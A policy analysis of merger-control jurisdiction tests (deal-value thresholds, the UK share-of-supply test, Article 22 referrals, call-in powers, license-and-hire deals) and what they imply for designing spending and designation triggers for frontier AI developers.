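Changing these estimates can move a deal across the threshold. Suppose a buyer pays €330 million at closing and promises another €150 million in three years if a product wins approval. With the guidance's figures of an 85 percent chance of approval and a 10 percent discount rate, the promise is worth €96 million and the deal €426 million, so the companies must notify it in Germany. If they put the chance of approval at 70 percent and the discount rate at 15 percent, the promise is worth €69 million and the deal €399 million, just below the threshold.

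To prevent this, the authorities expect companies to explain their assumptions, including any other scenarios they discussed and why they thought them less likely. The closer a deal is to the threshold, the more detail the authorities want. But companies that conclude they are below the threshold don't file anything, so the authorities will see the assumptions only if they hear of the deal and ask. If the value of the payment rises after closing, the companies still don't have to notify the authorities.

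### What counts as a substantial local business

The target's activity must be current, connected to a market and more than marginal. The authorities suggest measuring it with industry-standard figures that are hard to manipulate, such as an app's monthly active users. The examples below come from their guidance and assume that the deal's price meets the threshold.

| Target | Local activity | Notify in Germany? | Notify in Austria? |
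|---|---|---|---|
| Free messaging app | 1 million users in Germany, 100,000 in Austria | Yes | Yes |
| Established maker of special motors | About €2 million in sales in each country, factory in Austria | No | Yes |
| University spin-off with a drug in late clinical trials | Laboratory in Germany, nothing in Austria | Yes | No |

The motor maker doesn't have to notify in Germany because sales are a fair measure of a company's position in an old industry, and its turnover of €2 million is far below Germany's usual €17.5 million threshold for the target. For research, the authorities look at where the researchers work and whether the company is likely to sell the results in the country.

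Companies and authorities have often disagreed in court about this condition. In February 2025 the Higher Regional Court of Düsseldorf ruled against Germany's Federal Cartel Office over Adobe's purchases of the software companies Magento and Marketo. The office had argued after the deals closed that Adobe should have notified them because of their high prices, despite the targets' low German turnover (Norton Rose Fulbright's *High-deal value, low turnover* (2025)). The court looked at the targets' staff, presence and customers in Germany. It saw the price test as meant for markets where turnover is a poor guide, such as digital companies and innovative start-ups, according to CMS's *German court decision restricts expansive interpretation of the transaction value threshold*. LexBlog reports that an Austrian court similarly stopped that country's authority from reviewing Edwards' purchase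 of the heart-valve maker JenaValve because the link to Austria was too weak, and that the German office then gave up its own claim to review the deal.

Germany's Federal Court of Justice (Bundesgerichtshof) took a broader view in *Meta/Kustomer* in June 2025. Kustomer sells customer service software to businesses. In December 2021 the Federal Cartel Office formally found that Meta had to notify its purchase of the company. Meta did so under protest, and in February 2022 the office told it that there were no grounds to prohibit the deal. The European Commission, which was reviewing the deal at Austria's request, had already approved it with conditions. Meta still challenged the finding that it had to notify, along with a €25,000 fee.

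The Düsseldorf court had sided with Meta in 2022 because Kustomer had few business customers in Germany and earned only a small share of its turnover there. The Federal Court of Justice said the lower court had ignored the German consumers who deal with those businesses. Kustomer processed their data, and access to it could strengthen Meta in advertising. Technical access was enough for the purposes of notification, even if Kustomer's contracts might forbid Meta to use the data. The court also refused to weigh German activity against foreign sales, since the same amount of German activity would then count for a small company but not for one with a large business abroad.

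CMS's *German federal court confirms FCO's interpretation of transaction value thresholds* describes the ruling as creating legal certainty, which is true insofar as the ruling set a low bar. But the court accepted that companies have to make some judgements themselves. It reasoned that a buyer can make them because it will have thought about what the target could do for its business in that country.

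### The American test

The United States has used deal value much longer, under the Hart-Scott-Rodino Act of 1976. Since 17 February 2026, companies have had to report a deal only if the buyer will end up holding more than $133.9 million of the target's shares or assets. Above $535.5 million, the size of the companies no longer matters. Between the two figures, the deal must also meet what DLA Piper's *FTC announces 2026 HSR thresholds* calls the size-of-persons test. Broadly, one party must have sales or assets of at least $267.8 million and the other at least $26.8 million.

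The second test creates a smaller version of the gap in EU law. If a large company pays $400 million for a start-up with $5 million in sales and $10 million in assets, it doesn't have to report the deal, although the price is three times the lower threshold.

The American test differs from the German one in two other ways. It counts what the buyer will hold after the deal, whereas the German test counts only what the buyer pays for the shares it is buying now. The FTC also adjusts the American thresholds every year for changes in gross national product, as Cleary Gottlieb's *2026 HSR Thresholds Announced* (2026) explains. The main threshold was $126.4 million in 2025, according to Saul Ewing's *Federal Trade Commission Announces 2026 Hart-Scott-Rodino Threshold Increases* (2026).

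### Counting the deals just below the threshold

If companies ignored the threshold, the number of deals would change smoothly with deal size. An unusually large number of deals just below it, which economists call bunching, suggests that companies are arranging their deals to stay under it. Suppose the threshold is $100 million and researchers count deals in $5 million bands. They use the bands further from the threshold to estimate how many deals each nearby band would contain without it.

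| Deal value | Expected | Observed | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| $85–90 million | 56 | 57 | +1 |
| $90–95 million | 53 | 52 | −1 |
| $95–100 million | 50 | 70 | +20 |
| $100–105 million | 47 | 34 | −13 |
| $105–110 million | 44 | 37 | −7 |
| $110–115 million | 41 | 42 | +1 |

The band just below the threshold has 20 more deals than expected, an excess of 40 percent, and the two bands above the threshold have 20 fewer than expected in total. Companies most likely brought deals worth $100 million to $110 million under the threshold. If the number of deals above the threshold were as expected, the extra deals below it would more likely be small deals that companies made because they were exempt.

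*Stealth Acquisitions and Product Market Competition* (Kepler, Naiker and Stewart, 2023) found about 40 percent more US deals than expected just below the reporting thresholds. These deals tended to involve private companies, and their contracts gave the parties more room to assign a low value. More of them included payments that depended on later events, extra pay for the target's managers (for example, for staying on after the sale) and extended insurance for its directors and officers. Buyers also paid lower premiums in these deals, according to the researchers' summary on the CLS Blue Sky Blog.

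Such terms can lower the official price without making the seller much worse off. A buyer willing to pay $150 million for a company might offer $125 million at closing, $15 million if sales reach a target, and $10 million in pay for the founders if they stay three years. If the companies put the chance of reaching the target at 50 percent and treat the founders' pay as wages, they can value the deal at $132.5 million, $1.4 million below the American threshold.

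### What bunching can prove about intent

Bunching can be a coincidence when the numbers are small. If researchers expect 50 deals and find 70, the excess is unlikely to be luck, because random variation is usually about seven either way. If they expect ten and find 14, the excess is still 40 percent, but chance alone would produce 14 or more about one time in seven.

Buyers also like round prices, so some deals would cluster at $100 million even without a law. The US threshold helps to rule out this explanation because it is not a round number and changes every year. If the cluster moves with the threshold, from just under $126.4 million one year to just under $133.9 million the next, a preference for round numbers can't be the reason.

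Even strong bunching doesn't identify which companies priced their deals to stay under the threshold. In the table, 50 of the 70 deals just below the threshold would have been there without it, so a deal picked at random from the 70 has a 29 percent chance of being there because of the threshold.

The count also doesn't show why companies stay below the threshold. Some may want to hide a harmful merger, while others just want to avoid the filing fee and several weeks of waiting. Kepler and colleagues found that share values, profit margins and product prices rose for both the buyers and their competitors, which is consistent with weaker competition. Saving a filing fee wouldn't explain the competitors' higher prices.

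But harm isn't evidence of intent to evade either, because a deal can fall below the threshold for innocent reasons and still do damage. In *Stealth Mergers and Investment Outcomes*, Aggarwal and Baxamusa (2025) studied unreported purchases of listed companies, where the parties probably couldn't manipulate the size of the deal. These purchases were followed by less research spending, fewer patents and less competition than reported mergers were.

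### Drug deals and the higher American threshold

Evidence of intent would be stronger if it showed that the companies with most to fear from a review are the ones just below the threshold. *Killer Acquisitions* (Cunningham, Ederer and Ma, 2021) provides some evidence of this kind. It used data on drug development from 1989 to 2010 and found that acquired projects were 23.4 percent less likely to be developed if they overlapped with the buyer's own products. The effect was largest where the buyer faced little competition or its patents had a long time to run, which is when a new rival would have cost it most. The paper also argues that the gap did not arise simply because buyers chose weaker projects.

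"Killer Acquisitions" reports that the deals it classes as killer acquisitions, in which the buyer's and target's drugs overlap, occurred disproportionately just below the thresholds for antitrust scrutiny. This is stronger evidence that buyers were avoiding scrutiny than clustering among all deals would be, because a company that only wanted to avoid paperwork would have the same reason to stay below the threshold whether or not the drugs overlapped. But a pattern across many deals doesn't prove that any particular buyer set out to avoid review.

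*Stealth Consolidation* (Wollmann, 2019) studied the effects of raising the reporting threshold. An amendment passed in 2000 raised it from $15 million to $50 million, effective in 2001 (*The Hart-Scott-Rodino Act at Fifty*). Wollmann used a difference-in-differences design, which compares the change in a group affected by a reform with the change over the same period in an unaffected group. Antitrust investigations of the newly exempt deals fell to almost zero. Wollmann attributes practically all of the roughly 300 extra mergers a year between competitors to companies responding to the reduced scrutiny.

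Stapp (2019), in *New Paper Reveals “Stealth” Consolidation But Competitive Effects Remain Hidden*, objected that the study hadn't shown the extra mergers harmed competition. The criticism was fair, because some mergers between small competitors save money and hurt nobody.

According to Microeconomic Insights' *How to Get Away with Merger*, a later study of American dialysis clinics, unreported mergers almost completely escaped enforcement, concentrated local markets and made care worse, while the authorities policed reported mergers effectively. Requiring companies to report every dialysis merger between 1996 and 2017 would have cost about $10 million and produced roughly $2 billion in benefits. Few industries are as local as dialysis, so the ratio of benefits to costs probably wouldn't hold everywhere.

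### Valuing what an AI developer spends

Like deal-value thresholds, spending triggers for AI developers cover young firms, such as Alder, that a revenue test misses. But the result under either test can depend on how a firm values non-cash payments. Suppose a lab spends $900 million in cash over 36 months and pays a cloud company for more computing with 2 percent of its shares. At the $10 billion valuation from its latest funding round, those shares are worth $200 million, and its spending totals $1.1 billion. If a valuation report puts the lab at $4.5 billion, the shares are worth $90 million and the total is $990 million, just under the FRONTIER Act's $1 billion threshold.

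The German three-month average wouldn't help here, because it works only for listed shares. If developers could choose their own valuation method, as the companies in a German merger can, many would be able to justify the lower figure. A law could instead require them to use the price from the latest funding round. It should also specify how to count a promise to share future revenue with a supplier, which is much like an earn-out, and shares given to staff. Shares for founders and staff made up almost a sixth of WhatsApp's announced price.

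Regulators couldn't rely on bunching to catch developers that keep their spending just under the spending threshold. There are too few frontier developers to distinguish bunching from chance, and those below the threshold don't have to report what they spend. But because there are so few, a regulator could check them individually if every developer above the compute threshold had to report its total spending. It could then examine the accounts of any developer within, say, 20 percent of the spending threshold.

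Wollmann's results suggest that lawmakers should worry at least as much about setting the threshold too high. The American practice of raising the merger threshold as the economy grows would also be a poor model for AI spending thresholds, because computing prices are falling and a fixed threshold already exempts larger training runs each year.

A spending trigger also needs a local-link test. If a lab spends $2 billion in one country and offers its model in another, the second country needs a reason for its law to apply. The number of local users is a sensible measure for a model on public sale, but a lab that keeps its model in-house has none. A test based on where the researchers work would cover that lab, but the lab could move them. A law that accepts either link would be harder to avoid than one that relies on a single measure, and a low bar for the link, like the one in *Meta/Kustomer*,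 would give developers fewer grounds to dispute it.

Even so, some developers will go to court. The dispute over Kustomer lasted three and a half years, and several generations of AI models could come out in that time. The German court confirmed that the Federal Cartel Office can formally declare that a company must notify a deal, although the Office can't force the company to file. An AI regulator would need a stronger power, so that a developer it finds to be covered must comply during any appeal.

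## Flexible jurisdiction tests in merger control

In September 2020 the gene-sequencing company Illumina agreed to buy Grail, which was developing a blood test for early cancer detection, for $7.1 billion (Times of San Diego, 2024). The price was many times the value thresholds for merger review in Germany and Austria, but those countries also require the target to have substantial local operations. Grail had no sales anywhere and no business in Europe, so the deal met no fixed threshold there. The European Commission reviewed it anyway, under a new interpretation of an old clause in its merger law, and lost in court four years later.

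Britain's competition authority has reviewed deals with equally weak local links and won in court. The main difference is that the British Parliament had explicitly given it this discretion.

### Britain's share-of-supply test

Companies don't have to notify mergers in the United Kingdom. The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) chooses which deals to examine. Macfarlanes' *Refining the UK competition regime* sets out three tests, any one of which gives the CMA jurisdiction. The turnover test is based on the target's UK sales. A 2023 bill, since enacted, raised the threshold for this test from £70 million to £100 million, according to Shepherd and Wedderburn's *New draft law changes game*. A newer "hybrid" test covers purchases by companies that already have large UK sales and a large share of some activity, even if the target does something different.

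The CMA relies most on the third test, share of supply. Both companies must supply or buy the same kind of goods or services, and their combined share must be at least 25 percent in the UK or a substantial part of it.

Willkie's *Government Proposes Reset of the UK's Competition Regime* (2026) explains that the share-of-supply test doesn't involve a defined economic market. The CMA can pick goods or services "of any description" and measure them however it thinks appropriate. To calculate a market share, by contrast, an authority first has to show which products compete with one another.

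Suppose a large drug company employs 50 people in Britain on treatments for a rare disease, a start-up employs five, and all other firms together employ 145. The start-up has no sales, so the two companies don't overlap on that measure and the test isn't met. But they employ 55 of the 200 workers, or 27.5 percent, so the CMA can review the deal if it measures their share by staff.

The CMA applied this method in 2019 to Roche's $4.3 billion purchase of Spark Therapeutics, an American gene therapy company with no UK sales. It counted UK patents and UK staff working on haemophilia A treatments. It found no competition problem and cleared the deal in December, about ten months after the companies announced it. The US Federal Trade Commission finished its review the same day, so the British review probably wasn't the only cause of the delay.

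A year later the CMA went further. Sabre, which runs a system that travel agents use to book flights, had agreed to pay $360 million for Farelogix, an American company whose software helps airlines sell through agents. Farelogix was linked to Britain indirectly, because agents could use its software to book British Airways flights as part of trips sold by American Airlines. The CMA treated this as supplying a service to a UK airline and prohibited the deal in April 2020, two days after an American court refused to block it. Sabre gave up the purchase but still challenged the CMA's jurisdiction. In May 2021 the Competition Appeal Tribunal dismissed the challenge because the statute gave the CMA wide choice in how to define the category of services and how to measure their supply.

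### Material influence

The CMA can also review a purchase that gives the buyer "material influence" over the target's policy but not control, as long as the deal meets one of the three jurisdiction tests. EU merger law applies only when control changes hands.

BSkyB's purchase of 17.9 percent of the broadcaster ITV in 2006 shows that a small stake can give a buyer material influence over a company. Under British company law, major decisions such as issuing new shares to outside investors often need 75 percent of the votes cast, so anyone with more than 25 percent can block them. Many shareholders don't vote, and if fewer than 71.6 percent of the shares are voted, a 17.9 percent stake amounts to more than a quarter of the votes. The competition authorities found that BSkyB, as ITV's largest shareholder, could influence its policy. The government ordered BSkyB to cut its stake below 7.5 percent,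 and the courts upheld the finding of material influence.

The UK's material influence test is useful against companies that take a stake in a rival and stop just short of control, and the CMA has recently applied it to large technology companies' partnerships with AI labs. It also leaves investors less certain whether they are covered, because the size of the stake doesn't settle the question. For example, a 17.9 percent holder might have no material influence in a company with one majority owner.

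### Review after the deal closes

EU competition law also forbids dominant companies from abusing their position. In *Towercast* (2023), the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, held that national authorities can apply this rule to a takeover that falls below all merger thresholds.

The case began in 2016, when TDF, the leading operator of French television transmission masts, bought a smaller rival called Itas. The deal was below the French and EU thresholds. Another rival, Towercast, complained to the French competition authority, which replied that only merger law applied to takeovers. More than six years after the purchase, the Court of Justice disagreed. But it required proof that the takeover impeded competition so much that the remaining companies' behaviour depended on the dominant firm, not just that the buyer had become stronger.

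Belgium's authority has since used the ruling to investigate the telecoms company Proximus's purchase of the internet provider EDPnet and a tie-up between two of the country's main flour suppliers, according to Weil's *Catch Me If You Can*. This route covers only buyers that are already dominant, as Cleary Gottlieb's *Illumina/GRAIL* points out, so it would not help against a large company entering a new market. It also applies after a deal is done, and Freshfields' *Landmark reversal in Illumina/Grail* reports that a senior Commission representative called such reviews "messier" than advance review. An AI law that took the same approach would deal with a dangerous model only after its release.

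### The new reading of Article 22

Article 22 of the EU Merger Regulation lets a member state ask the Commission to examine a deal below the EU's turnover thresholds. The deal must affect trade between member states and threaten to significantly affect competition in that state. Lawyers call this the Dutch clause, because the Netherlands had no merger law of its own when governments agreed the regulation in 1989.

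A&L Goodbody's *European Commission accepts further referrals of non-notifiable acquisitions from Member States* reports that the Commission for years discouraged states from referring deals they couldn't review themselves. The Commission later considered a deal-value threshold to cover acquisitions of start-ups with little turnover. Kluwer Competition Law Blog's *EU General Court Confirms European Commission's Article 22 EUMR Referral Policy* (2022) reports that the Commission instead changed its practice on Article 22 referrals, which needed no amendment to the regulation. Margrethe Vestager, then the EU's competition commissioner, announced the new approach on 11 September 2020, and the Commission published guidance in March 2021.

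Illumina and Grail announced their deal ten days after Vestager's speech. After receiving a complaint, the Commission invited member states to refer the deal. France made the request, and Belgium, Greece, the Netherlands, Iceland and Norway joined. Schwager (2024), who heads a Commission unit that works on mergers, notes in *Illumina & GRAIL v/ Commission* that none of the six had jurisdiction under its own law.

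The Commission accepted the referral request on 20 April 2021, seven months after the companies had announced the deal. A state has only 15 working days to make a request, but that period starts when somebody makes the deal "known" to the state. The General Court, the EU's lower court, later held that a press announcement isn't enough, because the state must receive the information it needs for a first assessment. A deal that had been in the newspapers for months could therefore still be open to referral.

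Illumina sued eight days after the Commission accepted the request. It completed the purchase in August 2021 without waiting for approval. The General Court rejected its case in July 2022. The Commission prohibited the deal that September, later fined Illumina €432 million for closing early, and ordered it to undo the purchase. Illumina was also fighting the Federal Trade Commission over the deal in the United States. In June 2024 Illumina made Grail an independent public company.

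On 3 September 2024, the Court of Justice ruled that the Commission had never had jurisdiction. The clause itself was too short and general to settle the question, so the Court turned to the drafting history, which showed that Article 22 was meant for states without a merger law, not as a way to make up for rigid thresholds. The rest of the regulation described the Commission as acting in place of a member state, which makes sense only if the state could have acted itself. The preamble referred to other states that were "also competent" to review a deal.

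In *Illumina-Grail merger* (2024), the Court of Justice of the EU also described thresholds as "an important guarantee of foreseeability and legal certainty" for companies, which must be able to work out easily whether a deal needs review and by which authority. Schwager notes that the Court pointed to a lawful way of dealing with missed deals, which is for member states to change the EU thresholds by a qualified majority vote.

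Oddly, the judgment still let Luxembourg, which had no merger law in 2024, refer any deal that met Article 22's two conditions, including one like Illumina's, while France could refer only deals that French law covered.

Three days after the judgment, the Commission withdrew its decisions in the case, including the prohibition and the fine. Illumina (2024) welcomed the ruling, but by then it owned only 14.5 percent of Grail.

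### National call-in powers and Nvidia's challenge

A call-in power lets an authority demand notification of a particular deal that falls below its thresholds. IEU Monitoring's *Illumina-Grail merger* (2024) reproduces Vestager's statement from the day of the judgment, in which she said the Commission would keep accepting referrals from states with jurisdiction under their own rules. She added that there were already more possibilities for referral than when France had referred the Grail deal, because several states had introduced call-in powers in the previous few years.

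Eight states had merger call-in powers by early 2025, according to Weil: Denmark, Hungary, Ireland, Italy, Latvia, Lithuania, Slovenia and Sweden. The Czech authority had proposed one, and the French authority was consulting on a choice between a targeted call-in power, compulsory notification by companies with significant market power, and no new merger powers. The Dutch authority was considering raising its turnover thresholds by a third, which would free many ordinary deals from review, in exchange for the power to call in a purchase where one company had turnover of, for example, €30 million and the other had none.

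Under a power Italy adopted in 2022, its competition authority can call in a deal if the companies' combined worldwide turnover exceeds €5 billion or the deal meets one of the two national turnover thresholds. The authority must also see concrete risks to competition in Italy and act within six months of completion.

Italy used the power in 2024 when Nvidia, the main supplier of AI data-centre chips, bought an Israeli start-up, Run:ai. Run:ai's software shares out work among those chips, and the two companies had worked together since 2020 (Kluwer Competition Law Blog's *The Italian Competition Authority Refers to the Commission the Nvidia/Run:ai Acquisition* (2024)). Run:ai's revenue was negligible, according to a Commission announcement carried by EU Reporter. Italy called in the deal and referred it to the Commission, which accepted the referral on 31 October 2024 and approved the purchase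 without conditions on 20 December. This was the first Article 22 referral the Commission had accepted since the Illumina judgment.

Nvidia sued three weeks after winning approval. Its two arguments are that the referral came too late and that Article 22 doesn't allow a referral based on what it calls "loosely defined, ex post, discretionary call-in powers" (Official Journal of the European Union, *Action brought on 10 January 2025*, 2025). A company can't tell from its accounts whether Italy will call in its deal, so Nvidia can argue that the Illumina judgment's reasoning about foreseeability applies to its case too.

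The Commission has a better case than it had against Illumina. In 2024 the Court objected that the six countries had no power to review the deal themselves, whereas Italy's parliament had enacted such a power. At a hearing in March 2026, the judges asked Nvidia why it hadn't challenged the call-in before the Italian courts (Boyce, 2026, *Nvidia quizzed by EU judges on why it didn’t appeal Italian call-in*). The question suggests that some of them see the Italian decision as a matter for Italian law. Still, the Illumina judgment didn't expressly deal with call-in powers.

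Nine countries, including Italy, France and the Netherlands, joined the case on the Commission's side, and a US technology lobby group, Chamber of Progress, joined on Nvidia's (Boyce and Crofts (2025), in *Nvidia gets backing from Chamber of Progress in EU court battle*). The case was still undecided in June 2026, and no judgment has been reported since. In Boyce's *Nvidia defeat would be 'huge headache' for merger call-ins, Irish official says* (2026), the official, Geoffrey Gray, warns that if the Commission lost, several national authorities would each have to review the same called-in deal, at different times. Companies would then face more reviews, so a win for Nvidia might not help other buyers.

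### How often authorities used these powers, and what they cost

Britain's flexible share-of-supply test gave the CMA jurisdiction in more than three-quarters of its first-stage merger cases over the three years before the 2026 reform proposals, according to Paul, Weiss' *UK Government Consults on Sweeping Reforms to the Mergers and Markets Regimes*.

The Commission accepted few referrals under its new reading of Article 22. In three years it considered more than 100 deals below the thresholds (Morrison Foerster's *Illumina Grail*) but accepted referrals of only three. Bird & Bird's *Never two without three* describes the second and third. In one, the chip company Qualcomm was buying Autotalks, which makes chips that let vehicles communicate. In the other, the German energy exchange EEX was buying Nasdaq's Nordic power business. Three referrals in three years is one a year, compared with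 the 17 or so deals a year that the Commission's own study had identified as possibly meriting review.

The Commission approved none of the three deals. It prohibited Illumina's, and the companies dropped the other two before the Court ruled, although Qualcomm later revived its purchase of Autotalks and completed it in June 2025. These outcomes are some evidence that officials chose serious cases, but companies also abandon deals because long reviews are expensive, so they don't prove that all three deals would have harmed competition. Sabre's case is also ambiguous because the British authority and an American court reached opposite conclusions about the deal.

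The policy burdened many more companies than these. Before 2021, a buyer whose deal was below every threshold knew that it was safe from review. De Brauw's *Below-threshold referrals to Commission may make all M&A deals subject to review* describes how the new policy removed that certainty. JD Supra's *Catching Below-Threshold Mergers* reports that lawyers told their clients to allow for a possible referral in the deal's timetable, closing conditions and terms on who bears the risk. The Commission used the power three times, but hundreds of companies may have paid for such advice.

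Companies can plan around a discretionary power more easily if it expires and if some deals are always exempt. The four powers differ greatly in this respect.

| Power | Deadline for the authority | Who is always safe |
|---|---|---|
| UK share-of-supply test | Four months after the deal closes or becomes public, whichever is later | Companies that all have UK turnover of £10 million or less |
| Italian call-in | Six months after closing | Companies with €5 billion or less in combined turnover that meet neither national threshold |
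| Article 22, as used from 2021 to 2024 | 15 working days after a state has enough information | Nobody, on the basis of size |
| Abuse of dominance | No merger deadline | Buyers that are not dominant |

Article 22 gave companies the least protection, and it is the one that failed in court. But it also had the weakest basis in the legislation, so the lack of a safe harbour can't fully explain the failure.

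### Britain's plan to make its tests more predictable

The British tests have survived in court, but businesses dislike them. Cleary Gottlieb's *CGSH response to DBT competition reform consultation* argues that the CMA has stretched them to cover deals with minimal connection to the UK.

The government's January 2026 consultation proposed a closed list of factors for each test. The CMA could measure a share of supply only by value, cost, price, quantity, capacity or number of workers employed. The law now also allows "some other criterion, of whatever nature". For material influence, the list would cover shareholdings and voting rights, board seats, vetoes over strategic decisions, access to confidential information, and commercial, financial or consultancy arrangements (Linklaters' *Thirty-first Platypus Post*).

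These lists would probably change few results. In Roche's case, the CMA could no longer count patents, but it could still count staff. In Sabre's, the difficulty was how the CMA described the service, which the list of measures doesn't restrict. The list for material influence includes stakes of at least 15 percent, but also smaller stakes combined with other factors, so a stake below 15 percent would not be a safe harbour. Macfarlanes argues in an article on Mondaq that the CMA would still have had grounds for its inquiries into AI partnerships.

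Other law firms reached similar conclusions. Slaughter and May sees the changes as doing little more than codifying current practice, and Ashurst says they won't make the system more predictable. In *Refining our Competition Regime Consultation*, the CMA supports the vast majority of the wider package. Authorities rarely welcome a real loss of power, so this support fits the law firms' reading, though the CMA may also have wanted clearer rules.

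The government announced a Competition Reform Bill in the King's Speech, its programme of planned legislation, on 13 May 2026, without having formally responded to the consultation (Norton Rose Fulbright's *Pushing ahead* (2026)). Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *King's Speech* says the bill is meant to make it clearer whether the CMA is likely to review a merger. The government that ran the consultation has since left office, and the Department for Business and Trade's *Refining our competition regime* page still says that officials are analysing the responses. The CMA keeps its open-ended tests until Parliament changes the law.

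### What this means for designating AI developers

The European Commission's power to designate AI models has a much firmer legal basis than its use of Article 22 had, because the AI Act expressly grants the power and lists the criteria for using it. A provider could argue that the Commission had applied the criteria badly, but would struggle to argue that it had no power to act. Sabre was in much the same position when it lost its case.

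The three American state laws don't give any official a comparable power. New York could try to use the words "acting in concert" to add together the compute of two companies that had split a training run, but legislators never clearly gave that general phrase this purpose. The state might still win, because the phrase is in the Act. The companies could argue, as Illumina did, that they had checked the thresholds and had no way of knowing that the law covered them. Although EU judgments don't bind American courts, judges anywhere are likely to take that complaint seriously when a fine depends on it. A sentence in the statute saying who can designate a developer, and on what grounds, would avoid most of the dispute.

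A regulator also needs to know about a developer before designating it. The Commission learned of the Grail acquisition through a complaint. The EU's Digital Markets Act now requires the largest platform companies to tell the Commission about their planned acquisitions, and JD Supra notes that national authorities can use this information to request a referral. The state AI laws give regulators no similar information about developers that decide they aren't large. A yearly spending report from every developer above the compute threshold would fill this gap, especially if it also named the developer's main backers.

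Time limits need a different design in AI law. A merger happens once, so a buyer can reasonably ask for permanent protection from review after four or six months. A lab can train a far more capable model next year, and a permanent exemption would cover that model too. A lab could reasonably ask for a decision within a fixed time, say 40 working days after it files complete information. It could ask for that decision to stand until it starts a substantially larger training run or significantly changes its model. It could also ask that duties begin on the date of designation, so that it isn't fined for months when it had no reason to think it was covered.

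Safe harbours carry more risk, because each one is a threshold that a developer can try to stay under. The British £10 million safe harbour protects a deal only if all the companies in it are small, so Roche couldn't have relied on Spark's lack of UK sales. If an AI safe harbour were instead based only on a lab's own accounts, a large company could pay for a training run by a small independent lab, and the lab would be safe from designation however dangerous its model was. To prevent this, the safe harbour would have to count the resources of whoever pays for the lab's computing.

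## Licensing deals and team hires in place of acquisitions

A large company can get most of what it wants from an AI lab without buying it. In a license-and-hire deal, it licenses the lab's technology and hires the founders and researchers, while the lab's shareholders keep the company. Microsoft made the first well-known AI deal of this kind in March 2024 with Inflection, the start-up behind the chatbot Pi. Amazon, Google and Nvidia have since made similar deals.

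Merger authorities in Europe and the United States have had to consider whether these deals amount to takeovers. AI regulators will have a different problem, because the American state laws impose duties on whoever trained a model, and after a license-and-hire deal that company may have lost nearly everyone who knows how the model works.

### What moves and what stays

The fullest public description of such a deal is the CMA's *Microsoft Corporation’s hiring of certain former employees of Inflection* (2024), the British authority's decision on the case. Microsoft and Inflection agreed on five things:

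- Microsoft offered jobs to Inflection's staff. Nearly all of them accepted, including two of the co-founders, Mustafa Suleyman and Karén Simonyan.
- Microsoft paid for a non-exclusive licence to Inflection's intellectual property, which left Inflection free to license the same technology to others.
- Microsoft paid Inflection and its shareholders to give up any legal claims over the hiring.
- Microsoft increased a credit line it already provided to Inflection and lifted limits on how Inflection could use the money.
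- Microsoft agreed to lend Inflection some of its former engineers for a while, as technical support.

The people, their know-how and the right to use the technology moved to Microsoft. Inflection kept its shares, its products and ownership of its intellectual property. A company that does a deal like this also keeps its debts and any lawsuits over its past conduct, which would come with the company if somebody bought its shares. The licensee can still face claims over its own use of the technology.

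A licence may cover a model's weights, the numbers produced by training and needed to run the model, or only the tools for making models. In August 2026 Nvidia licensed Poolside's "Model Factory", the software the start-up had used to build its models.

### The main deals

Most of the prices below come from press reports, because the companies rarely publish them. Reports differ on the price of Nvidia's deal with Groq, which designs chips for running AI models. The price is $20 billion in The Next Web's *Nvidia pays Poolside $6bn to license its model factory* and $17 billion in Kitson's *US investigates Nvidia deal with Groq over possible antitrust violation* (2026).

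| Deal | Date | Reported price | Form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft and Inflection | March 2024 | About $650 million | Non-exclusive licence; almost all staff |
| Amazon and Adept | June 2024 | Investors got back the $414 million they had put in | Licence; co-founders and much of the engineering team |
| Google and Character.AI | August 2024 | $2.7 billion | Licence; several key staff; Google also invested |
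| Meta and Scale AI | June 2025 | $14.3 billion | 49 percent stake; chief executive |
| Google and Windsurf | July 2025 | $2.4 billion | Non-exclusive licence; chief executive and other staff |
| Nvidia and Enfabrica | September 2025 | Over $900 million | Licence; chief executive and other key staff |
| Nvidia and Groq | December 2025 | $17 billion or $20 billion | Non-exclusive licence; founder and other executives |
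| Google and Hume AI | January 2026 | Not reported | Non-exclusive licence; chief executive and about seven engineers |
| Google and Contextual AI | May 2026 | About $100 million | Licence; over 20 researchers, including the chief executive |
| Nvidia and Poolside | August 2026 | $6 billion, plus a $1 billion investment | Non-exclusive licence; job offers to 109 staff; founders stay |

The Scale AI deal differs from the others because Meta bought a large minority stake. Entrepreneur's *This AI Startup Just Received $900 Million From Nvidia* groups it with them because Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, left to join Meta's superintelligence team.

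According to the Federation of American Scientists, these licensing and hiring deals often hollow out the remaining company, but Groq still runs a cloud service. Investors valued Groq at $3.5 billion in August 2026. The Chinese news site Wallstreetcn puts its value before the deal at $7 billion.

Smaller deals get much less attention. Bloomberg Law's *Google Hires Staff From AI Startup Contextual In Licensing Deal* (2026) was the first report of that deal and relied on anonymous sources. The Decoder's *Google Deepmind goes on acquisition spree with three AI deals* covers both the Hume AI deal and Google's ordinary acquisition, in the same week, of a start-up with about twelve employees. Google was evidently willing to use either kind of deal for a very small company.

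### Why companies choose this form

One motive for these deals is avoiding merger review, which *The Rise of the Pracquisition* (Hutchinson, 2026) links closely to speed. The buyer doesn't have to negotiate a merger agreement, prepare a filing or wait out a review period, and it avoids the risk that the deal fails. In 2020, Penguin Random House agreed to buy the rival publisher Simon & Schuster for $2.2 billion. A court blocked the purchase nearly two years later, and Penguin had to pay a $200 million break-up fee.

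The licence also helps protect the founders from their investors. If the founders simply left, the investors could accuse them and the board of breaching their duties to the company. A large licence fee lets the board defend the deal as a sale of intellectual property and gives the investors some money back. In Inflection's case, Hutchinson puts the licence at $620 million and the waiver at $30 million.

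Tax probably doesn't explain the choice of a licensing deal and team hire over an acquisition, at least for the staff. In an "acquihire", an older type of deal, a company bought a whole start-up mainly to get its engineers. The engineers' share of the price counted as payment for their stock, so they paid tax on it as a capital gain. Pay from a new employer is ordinary income, which is usually taxed more heavily.

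Some buyers don't want the rest of the company. Microsoft told the CMA that it had no use for a second chatbot, Pi's users or another trademark, because it already had its own assistant, Copilot. And some sellers are short of money. Poolside told its investors that it had six weeks to raise $2 billion for a cluster of 40,000 Nvidia chips, and lost the cluster when it failed to raise the money.

Six of the ten deals came before California signed the first of the state AI laws in September 2025, so AI rules are very unlikely to have motivated them. Companies developed this deal structure for other purposes, and a lab that wanted to avoid an AI trigger could now copy it.

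### Microsoft and Inflection before the British authority

The CMA can review a merger only if two "enterprises" come under common ownership or control. British law defines an enterprise as the activities, or part of the activities, of a business, so a deal can qualify even if no company changes hands. But the UK Supreme Court has held that buying "bare assets" isn't enough. A buyer that gets only what it could have got by buying equipment and hiring staff on the open market has not acquired an enterprise.

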